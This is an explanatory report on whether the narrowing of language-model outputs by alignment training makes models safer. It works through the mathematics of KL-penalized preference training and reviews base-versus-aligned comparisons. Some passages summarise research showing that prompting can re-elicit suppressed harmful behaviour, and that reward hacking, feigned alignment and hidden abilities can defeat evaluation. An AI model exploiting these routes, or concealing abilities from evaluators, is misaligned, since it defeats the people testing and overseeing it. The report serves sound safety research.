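# Reduced output diversity in aligned language models: a safety cost or a safety benefit?

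## What output diversity is and why its safety value is disputed

Output diversity is how much a language model's answers to the same prompt vary in wording or meaning across repeated samples. Models usually have less of it after they are trained to follow instructions and human preferences. Users noticed this early. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, by the research group EleutherAI, mentions the well-known complaint that ChatGPT could not seem to come up with more than a handful of jokes. Researchers disagree about whether the loss makes models safer or more dangerous, partly because they measure different things and define "safe" differently.

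### How a model produces text

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the process repeats with the longer text. Rios-Sialer (2026) represents the possible outputs as a tree in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*. Each node is a string, each branch is a possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. The same tree contains refusals, helpful replies and gibberish, with very different probabilities.

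Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities of possible next tokens before the model samples one. At temperature T, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 94 and 6, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 67 and 33. Greedy decoding, the limit as temperature approaches zero, always takes the most probable next token, so each prompt gives one answer. Because any model looks uniform under greedy decoding, comparing the diversity of two models means little unless both run at the same settings. Raising the temperature is a poor way to increase diversity because it makes nonsensical tokens more likely along with interesting ones. Rios-Sialer, drawing on earlier experiments, notes that incoherence grows faster than novelty.

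### From base model to aligned model

Developers first train a base model, which only predicts text, on a very large and varied collection of writing. All later training is called post-training, and the resulting model is called an aligned model. "Aligned" here describes the aim of post-training, whether or not the training achieved it.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers, just as it earlier learned to predict web pages. The fine-tuning data is much smaller than the web data and far more uniform in tone.

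Developers use preference training to teach models qualities that nobody can write down as a formula. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference data as a proxy signal for these qualities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the compared pairs, without the second model. Both methods normally keep the model near its starting point with a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model.

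Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference judgments with an automatic check, such as a unit test for a program or the known answer to an arithmetic problem. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the passing attempts more likely.

### Putting a number on diversity

For example, a narrow model given the same prompt ten times might answer A nine times and B once, while a broad model might answer A, B, C, D and E twice each. Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. It is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over all the answers, where p is each answer's probability, and it is zero when one answer is certain. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of answers, which is easier to picture.

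A second measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table treats the shares in the ten samples as the models' true probabilities.

| | Narrow model (9–1) | Broad model (2–2–2–2–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.47 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Effective number of answers | 1.4 | 5 |
| Pass@1 and pass@10 if A is correct | 90%, nearly 100% | 20%, 89% |
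| Pass@1 and pass@10 if B is correct | 10%, 65% | 20%, 89% |
| Pass@1 and pass@10 if C is correct | 0%, 0% | 20%, 89% |

The narrow model is much better if its most frequent answer is right, and useless if the right answer is C. But the zeros in the last row may not mean that those answers are impossible. Ten samples are too few to distinguish an impossible answer from one with a probability of one in a thousand. If C had that probability, the chance of seeing it at least once would be about 1 percent in ten samples and 63 percent in a thousand. Very improbable but possible outputs make up the tail of the distribution, and much of the safety argument is about what the tail contains.

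Researchers apply the same arithmetic to single tokens. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) average the entropy over the length of an answer and exponentiate it to get a "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens as the model writes. They find that it often shrinks as an answer goes on and that post-training shrinks it substantially. In this report, "narrowing" means a fall in diversity caused by post-training. Mode collapse is severe narrowing, in which nearly all the probability sits on one or a few answers even though others are just as good.

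The counts in the table, such as five or nine for A, depend on which strings are treated as the same answer. Two programs with different variable names but identical behaviour differ in wording but not in meaning. Rios-Sialer defines the diversity of a set of outputs, roughly, as the average rarity of its members, where a string is rare only if the model seldom produces it or anything similar. What counts as similar depends on what the evaluator cares about. A test that counts distinct words can therefore give a high diversity score to a batch of stories that all have the same plot.

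Variation within one model also differs from variation between models. Five models could each give nearly the same answer every time and still disagree with one another, or each give varied answers drawn from the same narrow range. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a survey of research on output variation, cites evidence of convergence both within models and across them. Dhingra adds that an aligned model may include several viewpoints in a single answer and then give nearly that same answer every time.

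### Five claims about safety

The simplest argument for narrowing is that it makes behaviour predictable. Testers who have seen ten near-identical answers can roughly predict the eleventh. Dhingra writes that commercial buyers want determinism and auditability, and that they treat inconsistent answers to the same question as a compliance failure. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which builds on the branching-factor research, locates this stability near the start of an answer, where alignment concentrates probability most sharply. In this argument, safety means assurance that a system will keep behaving as it did in testing. The argument is incomplete because output diversity describes variation across repeated samples from one prompt, whereas users and attackers rephrase their prompts. A model could answer each of two paraphrases with perfect consistency and still give opposite answers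 to the two.

Supporters also expect narrowing to suppress rare harmful outputs. Here safety means less harm per answer, and small probabilities matter because of scale. An output with a probability of one in 10,000 occurs about 100,000 times in a billion conversations, and cutting that probability a hundredfold still leaves about 1,000 cases. Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argues that the remainder is hard to eliminate. Dutt models alignment as changing the probabilities of the base model's possible outputs without reducing any of them to zero, and adds filters with limited computing power. In the paper's experiments, the estimated rate of harmful outputs fell as the filters received more computation, then levelled off above zero. Narrowing also moves probability toward whichever answer training favoured, whether or not it is harmless.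 In the example above, the narrow model gives the harmful answer one time in ten if that answer is B, but nine times in ten if it is A.

Rarity can be a problem for evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities. If narrowing makes a dangerous skill rare without erasing it, a short test will miss it, and a developer may release the model on false assurance. The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) relates to its own findings, is one reason to take this risk seriously. It holds that post-training mainly teaches a model to select among formats and abilities it already has. If so, a model may still have an ability it no longer shows, and the way to find out is elicitation, the set of methods for bringing out everything a model can do. Narrowing can therefore suppress an output for ordinary users and also conceal it from evaluators.

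Other critics worry about the effect on users. If millions of people draft and brainstorm with models that favour the same few answers, their own writing and thinking may grow more alike, an effect known as homogenization. This could happen even if no single answer is harmful and each user writes better than before. Testing for it therefore requires comparing groups, to see whether people who work with a model differ less from one another than people who work without it. Whether homogenization counts as a safety problem is disputed. Rios-Sialer complains that the field tends to put future catastrophes ahead of present social harms.

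Finally, narrowing may severely limit exploration in later training. Reinforcement learning depends on differences in score among a model's own attempts. Suppose the right answer to a training problem is C. Ten attempts by the broad model include C at least once 89 percent of the time, and training can then make C more probable. The narrow model produces ten failures with equal scores, so training has no differences to learn from. This is primarily a loss of capability, which anyone who fears fast progress might welcome. It affects safety if developers rely on later training to correct bad behaviour, because they cannot reward an alternative that the model never tries.

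### Positions in the dispute

Dhingra argues that whether variation is good or bad depends on the task and its goal, and distinguishes four contexts. Uniformity is useful when the goal is factual correctness, since a question about a capital city has one answer. Users who want stories or ideas need variety. Fair representation also requires variety, because a model that defaults to a dominant group erases the others. Safety, which Dhingra defines as robustness (keeping to set limits however users word a request), requires uniformity. A single question can fall under several contexts. For example, someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain should get consistent dosage warnings, verified facts about drug interactions, and a wide choice of treatments.

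Developers, however, train one model for all four contexts. Dhingra reports that researchers widely attribute the loss of creative variety to post-training with safety aims, and cites evidence that reward models trained for safety penalize African American English. Factual and safety goals reinforce each other in standard training, at the expense of the contexts that need variety. The framework is useful, but it places safety among the contexts that need uniformity largely because of how it defines safety. A definition that included sound capability testing would give variation across samples some safety value too. The framework also conflates hallucination with variety, since a model can repeat the same falsehood every time.

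Rios-Sialer goes further and wants homogenization to become a central concern of AI safety. One reason is justice, since minority experience is already underrepresented in the training data and models amplify what is dominant. Another is that rare events often decide outcomes, as edge cases do for self-driving cars and unusual patterns do in computer security, so a model that suppresses them misses the cases with the highest stakes. Rios-Sialer also fears that human experience will slowly narrow and people will lose influence over the culture they live in.

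In the paper's own small experiment, Rios-Sialer prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, for a love story about a nurse. By default the nurse was a woman in a heterosexual relationship. When the opening made the nurse male, same-sex couples became more common, and in some samples the model changed the plot so that the nurse turned out to be a woman. The experiment shows a strong default in one aligned model, but it did not test the base model, so it cannot show how much of that default came from post-training.

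Rios-Sialer also argues that post-training reduces diversity but cannot guarantee safety in return, and cites emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow malicious task makes a model misbehave broadly. That finding shows that alignment can fail, but not that lost diversity is the reason. Getting models to sample from the long tail also conflicts with suppressing rare harmful outputs, because those are in the tail too. Both sides would need a way to restore desirable rare outputs without restoring harmful ones.

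An older exchange is about whether narrowing is a defect at all. The pseudonymous writer janus reported in *Mysteries of mode collapse* that text-davinci-002, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3, was much more deterministic than the original. It gave one evasive answer after another when asked whether bugs are real. Jozdien (2022), in *Finetuning, RL, and GPT's world prior*, explained this by treating a base model as a distribution over worlds that might have produced its training text. Fine-tuning on unusually polite and neutral writing is then evidence for a world where people talk like that. The distribution shifts toward such worlds and also narrows, because the new data carry heavy weight. On this account, a higher temperature does little to undo the change, because fine-tuning has altered which continuations count as plausible.

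Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), and Jozdien raised the worry in the comments. Jozdien argued that a model weighted by a true approximation of our world should be about as safe as the things that normally happen in it. RLHF removes this property, on Jozdien's account, because making toxic conversations less likely also changes everything connected with them inside the model, in ways nobody designed. The worry came from a plan to use powerful models without turning them into agents. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) develops this plan, which is to choose the conditions under which a pure predictor's forecast is the output one wants. The paper warns that such a model might end up predicting the output of other AI systems.

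A commenter replied that the loss of entropy was real and "intentional", but that claims of other effects rested on misleading examples or no data. The commenter attributed nearly all the differences to supervised fine-tuning, and found it hard to see what safety property a model loses by predicting human demonstrators instead of internet text. Asking a base model what some future AI would write seemed far riskier to the commenter. Jozdien agreed about the entropy and the fine-tuning but was still concerned about knock-on effects, with admittedly low confidence.

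Some of the lost diversity is more clearly intentional than the rest. A developer who trains a model to refuse requests for weapon designs intends to remove variety in those answers. But in *Generative AI mode collapse*, the writer Gwern describes damage well beyond the intended assistant behavior, such as models that refuse to write poems without rhyme, which no safety aim requires. "Predictable" also has two meanings in this exchange. An aligned model is predictable in that its next answer will resemble its last. *Taking LLMs Seriously as Language Models* defends plain predictors because "you know what you're getting", meaning that their answers vary but reflect the data rather than an attempt to please.

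Christiano wrote in another comment that he had not seen anyone explain why lower entropy is a bad thing. In the same comment, he called RLHF obviously inadequate for really powerful models, because it cannot constrain a model that only pretends to be aligned and because human evaluators will eventually fail to understand what a proposed action would do. He thought RLHF was probably no less safe than conditioning an equally useful base model, and suspected that any differences were small and that only experiments could settle the question.

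## Mathematical analyses of why training narrows outputs

Christiano expected experiments to settle whether RLHF is less safe than the alternatives, but mathematics can answer part of the question first. Preference training with a KL penalty has an exact optimum, given by a formula for the probability that a perfectly trained model would assign to each possible answer. The formula has no term for harm, so an answer loses probability when the reward model scores it below other answers, whether it is dangerous or just slightly less popular.

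### The optimum of reward training with a KL penalty

Let p₀(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to an answer y, p(y) the probability that the trained model gives it, and r(y) its reward. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence of p from p₀:

J = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log[p(y)/p₀(y)]

The number β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. The KL divergence is the second sum, an average log-ratio that is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Now define a new distribution, in which Z is whatever total makes the probabilities add up to one:

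p\*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into J gives

J = β log Z − β Σ p(y) log[p(y)/p\*(y)]

Training cannot change the first term. The second is β times the KL divergence of p from p\*, so J is highest when p equals p\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the same proof in a few lines, and DPO has the same optimum. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

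p\*(a)/p\*(b) = [p₀(a)/p₀(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds between any two answers by exp(reward gap/β), and nothing else about the answers matters.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the optimum of KL-penalized training as an application of Bayes' rule. A doctor using Bayes' rule starts with the odds that a patient has a disease, based on how common it is, and multiplies them by the weight of a test result. Here the reference model supplies the starting odds, and exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence that an answer is the kind that earns reward. They show that without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the answer or answers with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and training explores every possible answer. They credit the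 penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity.

This reading partly answers Jozdien's worry that RLHF changes a model's picture of the world in ways nobody designed. At the optimum, the trained model is the base model's distribution updated on evidence, and outputs with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other. Where rewards differ, how far the odds move from the base model's depends on β.

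### A worked example

A β of 0.05 is realistic. Lambert's *Lecture 10* gives it as the current setting in open-instruct, an open training codebase, and *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. The table applies the formula to two good answers, which the reference model gives 60 and 40 percent of the time, and to a harmful output, which it gives 1 percent of the time. In the harmful cases, all the other answers have equal rewards.

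| Output | Before | Its reward against the alternatives | Odds multiplied by | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The likelier good answer | 60% | 0.1 higher | 7.4 | 92% |
| Harmful output | 1% | 1.0 lower | 0.000000002 | 2 in 100 billion |
| Harmful output | 1% | 0.1 lower | 0.14 | 0.14% |
| Harmful output | 1% | equal | 1 | 1% |
| Harmful output | 1% | 0.1 higher | 7.4 | 7% |

How much training suppresses the harmful output depends on the reward gap between it and the good answers. A wide gap nearly eliminates it. With no gap, its frequency doesn't change however long training runs, and if the reward model scores it slightly higher, training makes it seven times as common. The same factor, applied to the ratio between the two good answers, shifts them from 60/40 to 92/8 and reduces their effective number from 1.96 to 1.33. A gap of 0.1 therefore removes most of the harmless variety but leaves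 the harmful output at more than a tenth of its old rate.

However, training can suppress harmful outputs without reducing variety. Korbak and colleagues describe a target that gives forbidden outputs a probability of zero and leaves all others in their original proportions. A reward that was equal for every acceptable answer and far lower for every harmful one would come very close to this. The harmful output would almost vanish, and the good answers would stay at 60/40. The trade-off arises because reward models also rank acceptable answers against one another, and a small β turns slight differences in reward into large differences in probability.

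### Why harmless variety disappears

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. A gap of 0.1 means that 52.5 percent of raters prefer the higher-reward answer, and a gap of 1.0 means that 73 percent do. Slocum and colleagues use this link to express the optimum in terms of rater preferences. If a share p of raters prefer one of two answers, its probability after training is proportional to p₀ · p^(1/β) (Proposition 3.1). Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer one answer and the reference model gives both equal probability. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, and the raters' 4-to-1 odds become about a million to 1 in the trained model. At β = 0.05 they become about a trillion to 1.

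This exaggeration helps suppress harmful outputs. Suppose 20 percent of raters prefer a dangerously blunt piece of medical advice. A model that matched the raters' preferences in proportion would give that advice one time in five, while the optimal model at β = 0.1 would give it about one time in a million.

But the exaggeration applies equally to matters of taste and method. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem for which 60 percent of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40 percent use coordinates. With β = 0.1 and a neutral reference model, their formula reduces the coordinate method's share to 1.7 percent. If only coordinates work, the chance of trying them at least once in ten attempts drops from 99 percent to 16 percent.

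They also argue that a trained model will pick one of two synonyms nearly all the time even though raters hardly care which. This is true only for some settings. If raters are evenly split, the model stays evenly split. If raters prefer one synonym 52% of the time, the model picks it 83% of the time at β = 0.05 and almost always at β = 0.01.

Some exaggeration of the majority view may also correct mistakes. In the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37 percent of the time, and much of this was probably random error. Giving the majority extra weight would then filter out individual errors, as a majority vote does. This may partly explain why their own method, which controls diversity separately, worked best when it stopped short of matching opinion in proportion.

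Researchers disagree about which part of the objective narrows outputs. Slocum and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the KL penalty, because it combines a bonus for entropy with a pull toward text that is probable under the reference model, and a single coefficient, β, sets the weight of both. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward, which the penalty only opposes. Korbak's result favours the second explanation, since removing the penalty makes the collapse total.

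In practice the two accounts describe the same imbalance, in which reward has a weight of one and entropy has a small weight, β. Raising β to 0.5 would leave the two good answers in the example split about 65/35, but it would also suppress harmful outputs less. The harmful output with a reward 1.0 lower would fall only to 0.14 percent.

#### Targets with a single peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask whether a model trained with unlimited computing power and perfect optimization would produce diverse outputs. They count the model as diverse if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability, and find that common settings often rule this out. When the KL penalty is weak, small differences in reward have a very large effect. At a penalty weight of β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward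 gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by more than 10^43.

RLVR often gives every correct answer the same reward, which leaves the reference model's relative odds among those answers unchanged at any β. If the reference model reaches one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. Strictly speaking, training preserves the reference model's imbalance among correct answers rather than narrowing them.

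GX-Chen and colleagues tested equal rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce random integers that were either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. Across several values of β and repeated runs, all but one run with the ordinary penalty ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already produced more often. This collapse does not fully fit the formula. Equal rewards should have preserved the base model's odds, so a total collapse requires either very lopsided odds at the start or some effect of training that the formula omits.

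Two later analyses suggest what such forces might be. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that cannot represent the ideal target, a distribution that keeps all the valid answers in their original proportions. When the penalty meant to preserve the base model's variety has a small weight β, the best distribution the model can reach may be concentrated on very few valid answers, so the penalty can contribute to the loss of variety. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction.

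*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that whole strategies, unlike single answers, rarely earn equal rewards. Suppose one method solves a problem 90 percent of the time and another 88 percent, and training cannot improve either rate. At β = 0.001, that difference of 0.02 in average reward multiplies the odds of the model using the first method rather than the second by almost 500 million.

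Replacing the usual penalty with another measure of distance may not prevent narrowing. The forward KL divergence has a reputation for covering every good answer, but GX-Chen and colleagues show that using it as the penalty produces a different family of optima, which can be just as concentrated. *All Work And No Play* reaches a similar conclusion about forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL.

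#### Inherited preferences

The reference model can distort the result even when β is large. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) analyse β = 1, where the exaggeration disappears and the reward alone would reproduce the raters' preferences. The optimal model's odds between two answers are still the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds, so they match the raters' only if the reference model gives both answers equal probability. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 99 percent of the time and the other 1 percent, and 70 percent of raters prefer the rarer one. The trained model then gives the rarer answer only about 2 percent of the time.

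Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the reference odds are so lopsided that the model virtually ignores minority preferences. Neither a perfect reward model nor a different divergence prevents it. At β = 0.05, by contrast, the same 70 percent majority would multiply the odds by about 23 million, easily outweighing the reference odds. Either a large β, which preserves the reference model's ranking, or a small β, which favours the response most raters prefer, can therefore leave the less likely response with very little probability.

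Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided real reference models are by sampling two responses to each prompt from versions of Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open models from Meta. The probability of one response relative to the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length explains much of the lopsidedness, because every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one. If so, the test provides little evidence about lost opinions, because even when a long response is improbable as an exact string, many other strings express the same view.

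The KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the reference model, also keeps its text readable. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty on OPT-1.3B with a term that rewarded only entropy, perplexity rose from about 7 to more than 2,300. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is per token, and a value that high indicates gibberish. They had to restrict the entropy term to plausible text before they could use it.

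#### Raters who prefer familiar text

The analyses so far take raters' preferences as given, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that these preferences are biased toward familiar wording. They cite psychological findings that people like what they have encountered before and are more likely to believe statements that are easy to process. In their model, the reward is the answer's real usefulness plus α times its log-probability under the base model. Substituting this reward into the optimal policy raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. Any positive α therefore favours the base model's most typical answers, even among equally useful ones.

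*Verbalized Sampling* tests for this bias with 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two responses in each pair answer the same prompt and have the same correctness score. Raters still tended to find the more typical response more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model measured typicality. This is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but weaker evidence that the preference is irrational, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more typical.

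The size of the effect on a trained model is harder to establish. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 from log-probabilities per token, but the formula uses whole answers, so their estimate can't be used in it directly. If α were 0.57 and β were 0.05, the exponent would be about 12, and a 60/40 split would become 99/1. With the same β, even an α of 0.05 would square the reference probabilities and turn 60/40 into 69/31.

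Typicality bias is an unreliable safety mechanism. If a model had only two possible outputs, squaring their probabilities would cut a harmful one from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent, but it would do the same to an equally rare harmless one. A common falsehood or stereotype would also become more common, unless its lower usefulness outweighed its familiarity.

None of these arguments covers supervised fine-tuning, to which Jozdien's critic attributed most of the difference between base and aligned models. As Lambert explains, supervised fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL divergence from the training data to the model, so the optimal model is as varied as the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that outputs could be less or more varied than the target, depending on the model and dataset. Whether this stage narrows a model therefore depends largely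 on the demonstrations developers choose.

### Why suppressed behaviour can return

However wide the reward gap, exp(−gap/β) is never zero, so any output that has some probability under the reference model keeps some at the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct if collapse means that an output's probability falls to exactly zero, but an ordinary user will almost never see an answer with a probability of 2 in 100 billion. The guarantee is also a problem for safety, because harmful outputs that were possible under the reference model remain possible.

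Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that if alignment makes a behaviour rare but not impossible, prompting can still elicit it. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one with a small weight. Each sentence in the prompt that is more typical of the ill-behaved component multiplies the odds that this component is producing the text, so the prompt length needed grows only with the logarithm of the behaviour's rarity. In the worked example, a reward gap of 1.0 made the harmful output about 500 million times rarer. By their estimates for Meta's Llama models, only a few more sentences of prompting would offset that reduction.

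The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The model's distribution really does split into two such components, and the ill-behaved one stays ill-behaved after any prompt.
- The components remain distinguishable, so that each further sentence keeps adding evidence.
- The model's weights are fixed, and nothing outside the prompt intervenes while it writes.
- The user can enter a long enough prompt.

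The last two leave developers some ways to defend a model. A limit on prompt length can block the attack in principle, and the theorem does not cover filters or direct changes to the model's internal state. Conversation also makes the attack harder, because each well-behaved reply becomes evidence for the well-behaved component and the user must supply more text to overcome it.

Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in, a version of Llama 2 13B chat fine-tuned to show an undesirable trait. As prompts grew longer, the ordinary chat model's output moved toward the stand-in's at roughly the predicted pace. An instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. The components also appeared about five times as distinguishable in the chat model as in its base model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour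 both rarer and easier to elicit on purpose. Their evidence covers two traits in one family of models, and they leave the question open.

If the theorem applies, making harmful outputs rare protects users from encountering them by chance much better than it protects against people who look for them. The theorem would also give evaluators reason to expect that the right prompt can elicit a suppressed ability.

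### How real training departs from the formula

Developers do not train models to the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. The final distribution then depends on when training stops as well as on β. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the bias they describe, but note that the training target is still biased. Early stopping would leave more harmless variety and more harmful output than the formula predicts.

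The formula also assumes that training applies the right reward to every possible answer. In practice, the model learns only from answers it has sampled, which leaves out the rarest. Training on sampled answers can still change the probability of unsampled ones, because it alters the same weights, but the formula cannot predict by how much or in which direction. Unsampled answers make up much of the tail, where the safety argument depends most on the formula's predictions.

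Reward models also make mistakes, and dividing by β magnifies them. If a harmful output deserves a reward 0.1 below the alternatives but the reward model scores it 0.1 above them, its probability at β = 0.05 is 7 percent instead of 0.14 percent. These errors are partly systematic. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model in training can learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses, and that the raters may not represent the wider population. Their Bayesian account also does not explain some observed regularities, such as reward growing roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF.

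Much recent training has no KL penalty. Lambert notes that the developers of the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 left it out. In a project on agents that use a computer terminal, Lambert's own team found that a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and set β to zero. With β at zero, Korbak's result predicts total collapse onto the highest-scoring answers. Real runs may stop well short of that, partly because a model that learns from its own samples tends to find solutions close to where it started. The formula does not determine how far such a model will narrow.

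## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

The simplest way to measure how much post-training narrows a model's output is to give the same prompts to the model before and after post-training, sample many answers from each version and compare the spread. Users did this informally in 2022. Researchers have since done it more carefully, mostly on open models whose developers publish a copy, or checkpoint, from each stage of training.

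### The first informal observations

*Mysteries of mode collapse* compares text-davinci-002 with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave an evasive answer, often assigning the next token a probability above 99 percent. When janus changed words in the middle of the answer and let the model continue, the text adapted for a while and then usually returned to nearly the same last sentence, which left the question to each individual. janus called such endpoints attractors and found none in davinci.

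The best-known example is random numbers. When asked for an integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 concentrated it heavily on 97. Other prompts changed the most likely number, often to 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10 to 70 percent. But when janus made the prompt look like a Python interpreter session, text-davinci-002 gave a flatter distribution than davinci. It could still produce a wide spread of numbers, but its usual question-and-answer format hid this.

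Raising the temperature did not help. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text soon became nonsense, although it followed the same template until the first nonsensical token. To see why, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 99.9 percent, ten sensible alternatives share 0.1 percent, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share 0.001 percent. At a temperature of 1.4, the most likely token still has 98 percent. At 1.9 it has 68 percent, but the nonsensical tokens now have 27 percent and the sensible alternatives only 5 percent.

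janus originally blamed RLHF, in the title as well as the text, and later added a correction: several credible sources had said that OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a reply from the AI safety company Conjecture, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. The reply also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and the preference for 97 was gone. Across four prompts, the base model showed no consistent tendency to have the highest entropy.

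That evidence is weaker than it sounds. Two of the four prompts imitated a Python session and a command line, and janus had already found that a Python prompt removes the effect. The reply presents its conclusions as uncertain, and a later addition notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published after the reply was written, showed lower entropy after RLHF. One commenter objected that text-davinci-003 wrote much more monotonous poetry than text-davinci-002, and that single-token entropy can fail to capture this kind of sameness. A model may vary the wording of each line and still write the same cheerful poem every time.

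Supervised fine-tuning can be enough to reduce output diversity. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* tested every training stage of two open model families, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, on 15 tasks such as picking a digit or rolling a die. For each task, the researchers started the model's reply in 100 different ways, from "*drum roll* Your lucky number is:" to "According to my calculations, the number is", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening. The numbers the base models gave most often depended heavily on the opening. After supervised fine-tuning, the distribution was nearly the same for every opening, and it closely matched the base model's distribution for one of them. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly made the already common numbers more likely.

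This result gives the predictability argument some of the support it lacked, because outputs became more consistent across rewordings as well as across samples. However, the evidence covers only random choices from short lists, and the researchers varied only the start of the reply, not the user's request.

#### Does narrowing make a model resemble an agent?

janus also remarked that text-davinci-002, on prompts that caused mode collapse, behaved more like a coherent goal-directed agent than like a simulator of possible texts, and added that the significance was unclear. If the resemblance were real, narrowing might be a warning sign, because a system that steers toward one outcome despite disturbances is harder to correct.

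The evidence for it is thin. A memorized template would explain the return to a stock ending equally well. janus was also struck by a story about a lawyer hired by Google's LaMDA chatbot, in which the narrator kept leaving early. When Conjecture's researchers gave the same story to davinci, the narrator left in six of ten continuations. They used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model's continuations more alike, but the result suggests that leaving was a likely continuation of the story. Supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't reward outcomes, can also narrow a model's output severely without RLHF.

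A better case is an anecdote that Christiano told janus. OpenAI had accidentally trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories kept ending in wedding parties, whatever the prompt. At least once, the model ended the story it was writing with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. This looks more like steering, since the model reached the same outcome in different ways. But a reward for positive sentiment would teach this behavior directly, and nobody tested whether the model would steer toward weddings outside fiction.

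### Controlled measurements

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made the first controlled measurement of RLHF's effect on output diversity in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained their own models to compare supervised fine-tuning with RLHF from the same starting point. In summarization, RLHF made a model's answers more alike, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out, the same study found no meaningful difference on instruction-following tasks, a result that later discussions of narrowing often leave out.

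Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, in base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with up to 70 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers per prompt on tasks that included exam questions, news writing and stories. Overall, post-training reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold. The often-quoted fall from 12 to 1.2 applies only to the beginning of answers in strongly aligned models.

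Even the smaller reduction compounds over the length of an answer. The effective number of whole answers is the branching factor raised to the power of the answer's length in tokens, so halving the branching factor divides the effective number of 50-token answers by 2^50, about a quadrillion. Many of the lost answers would have differed only in wording, so a lower branching factor does not by itself show that a model produces fewer ideas.

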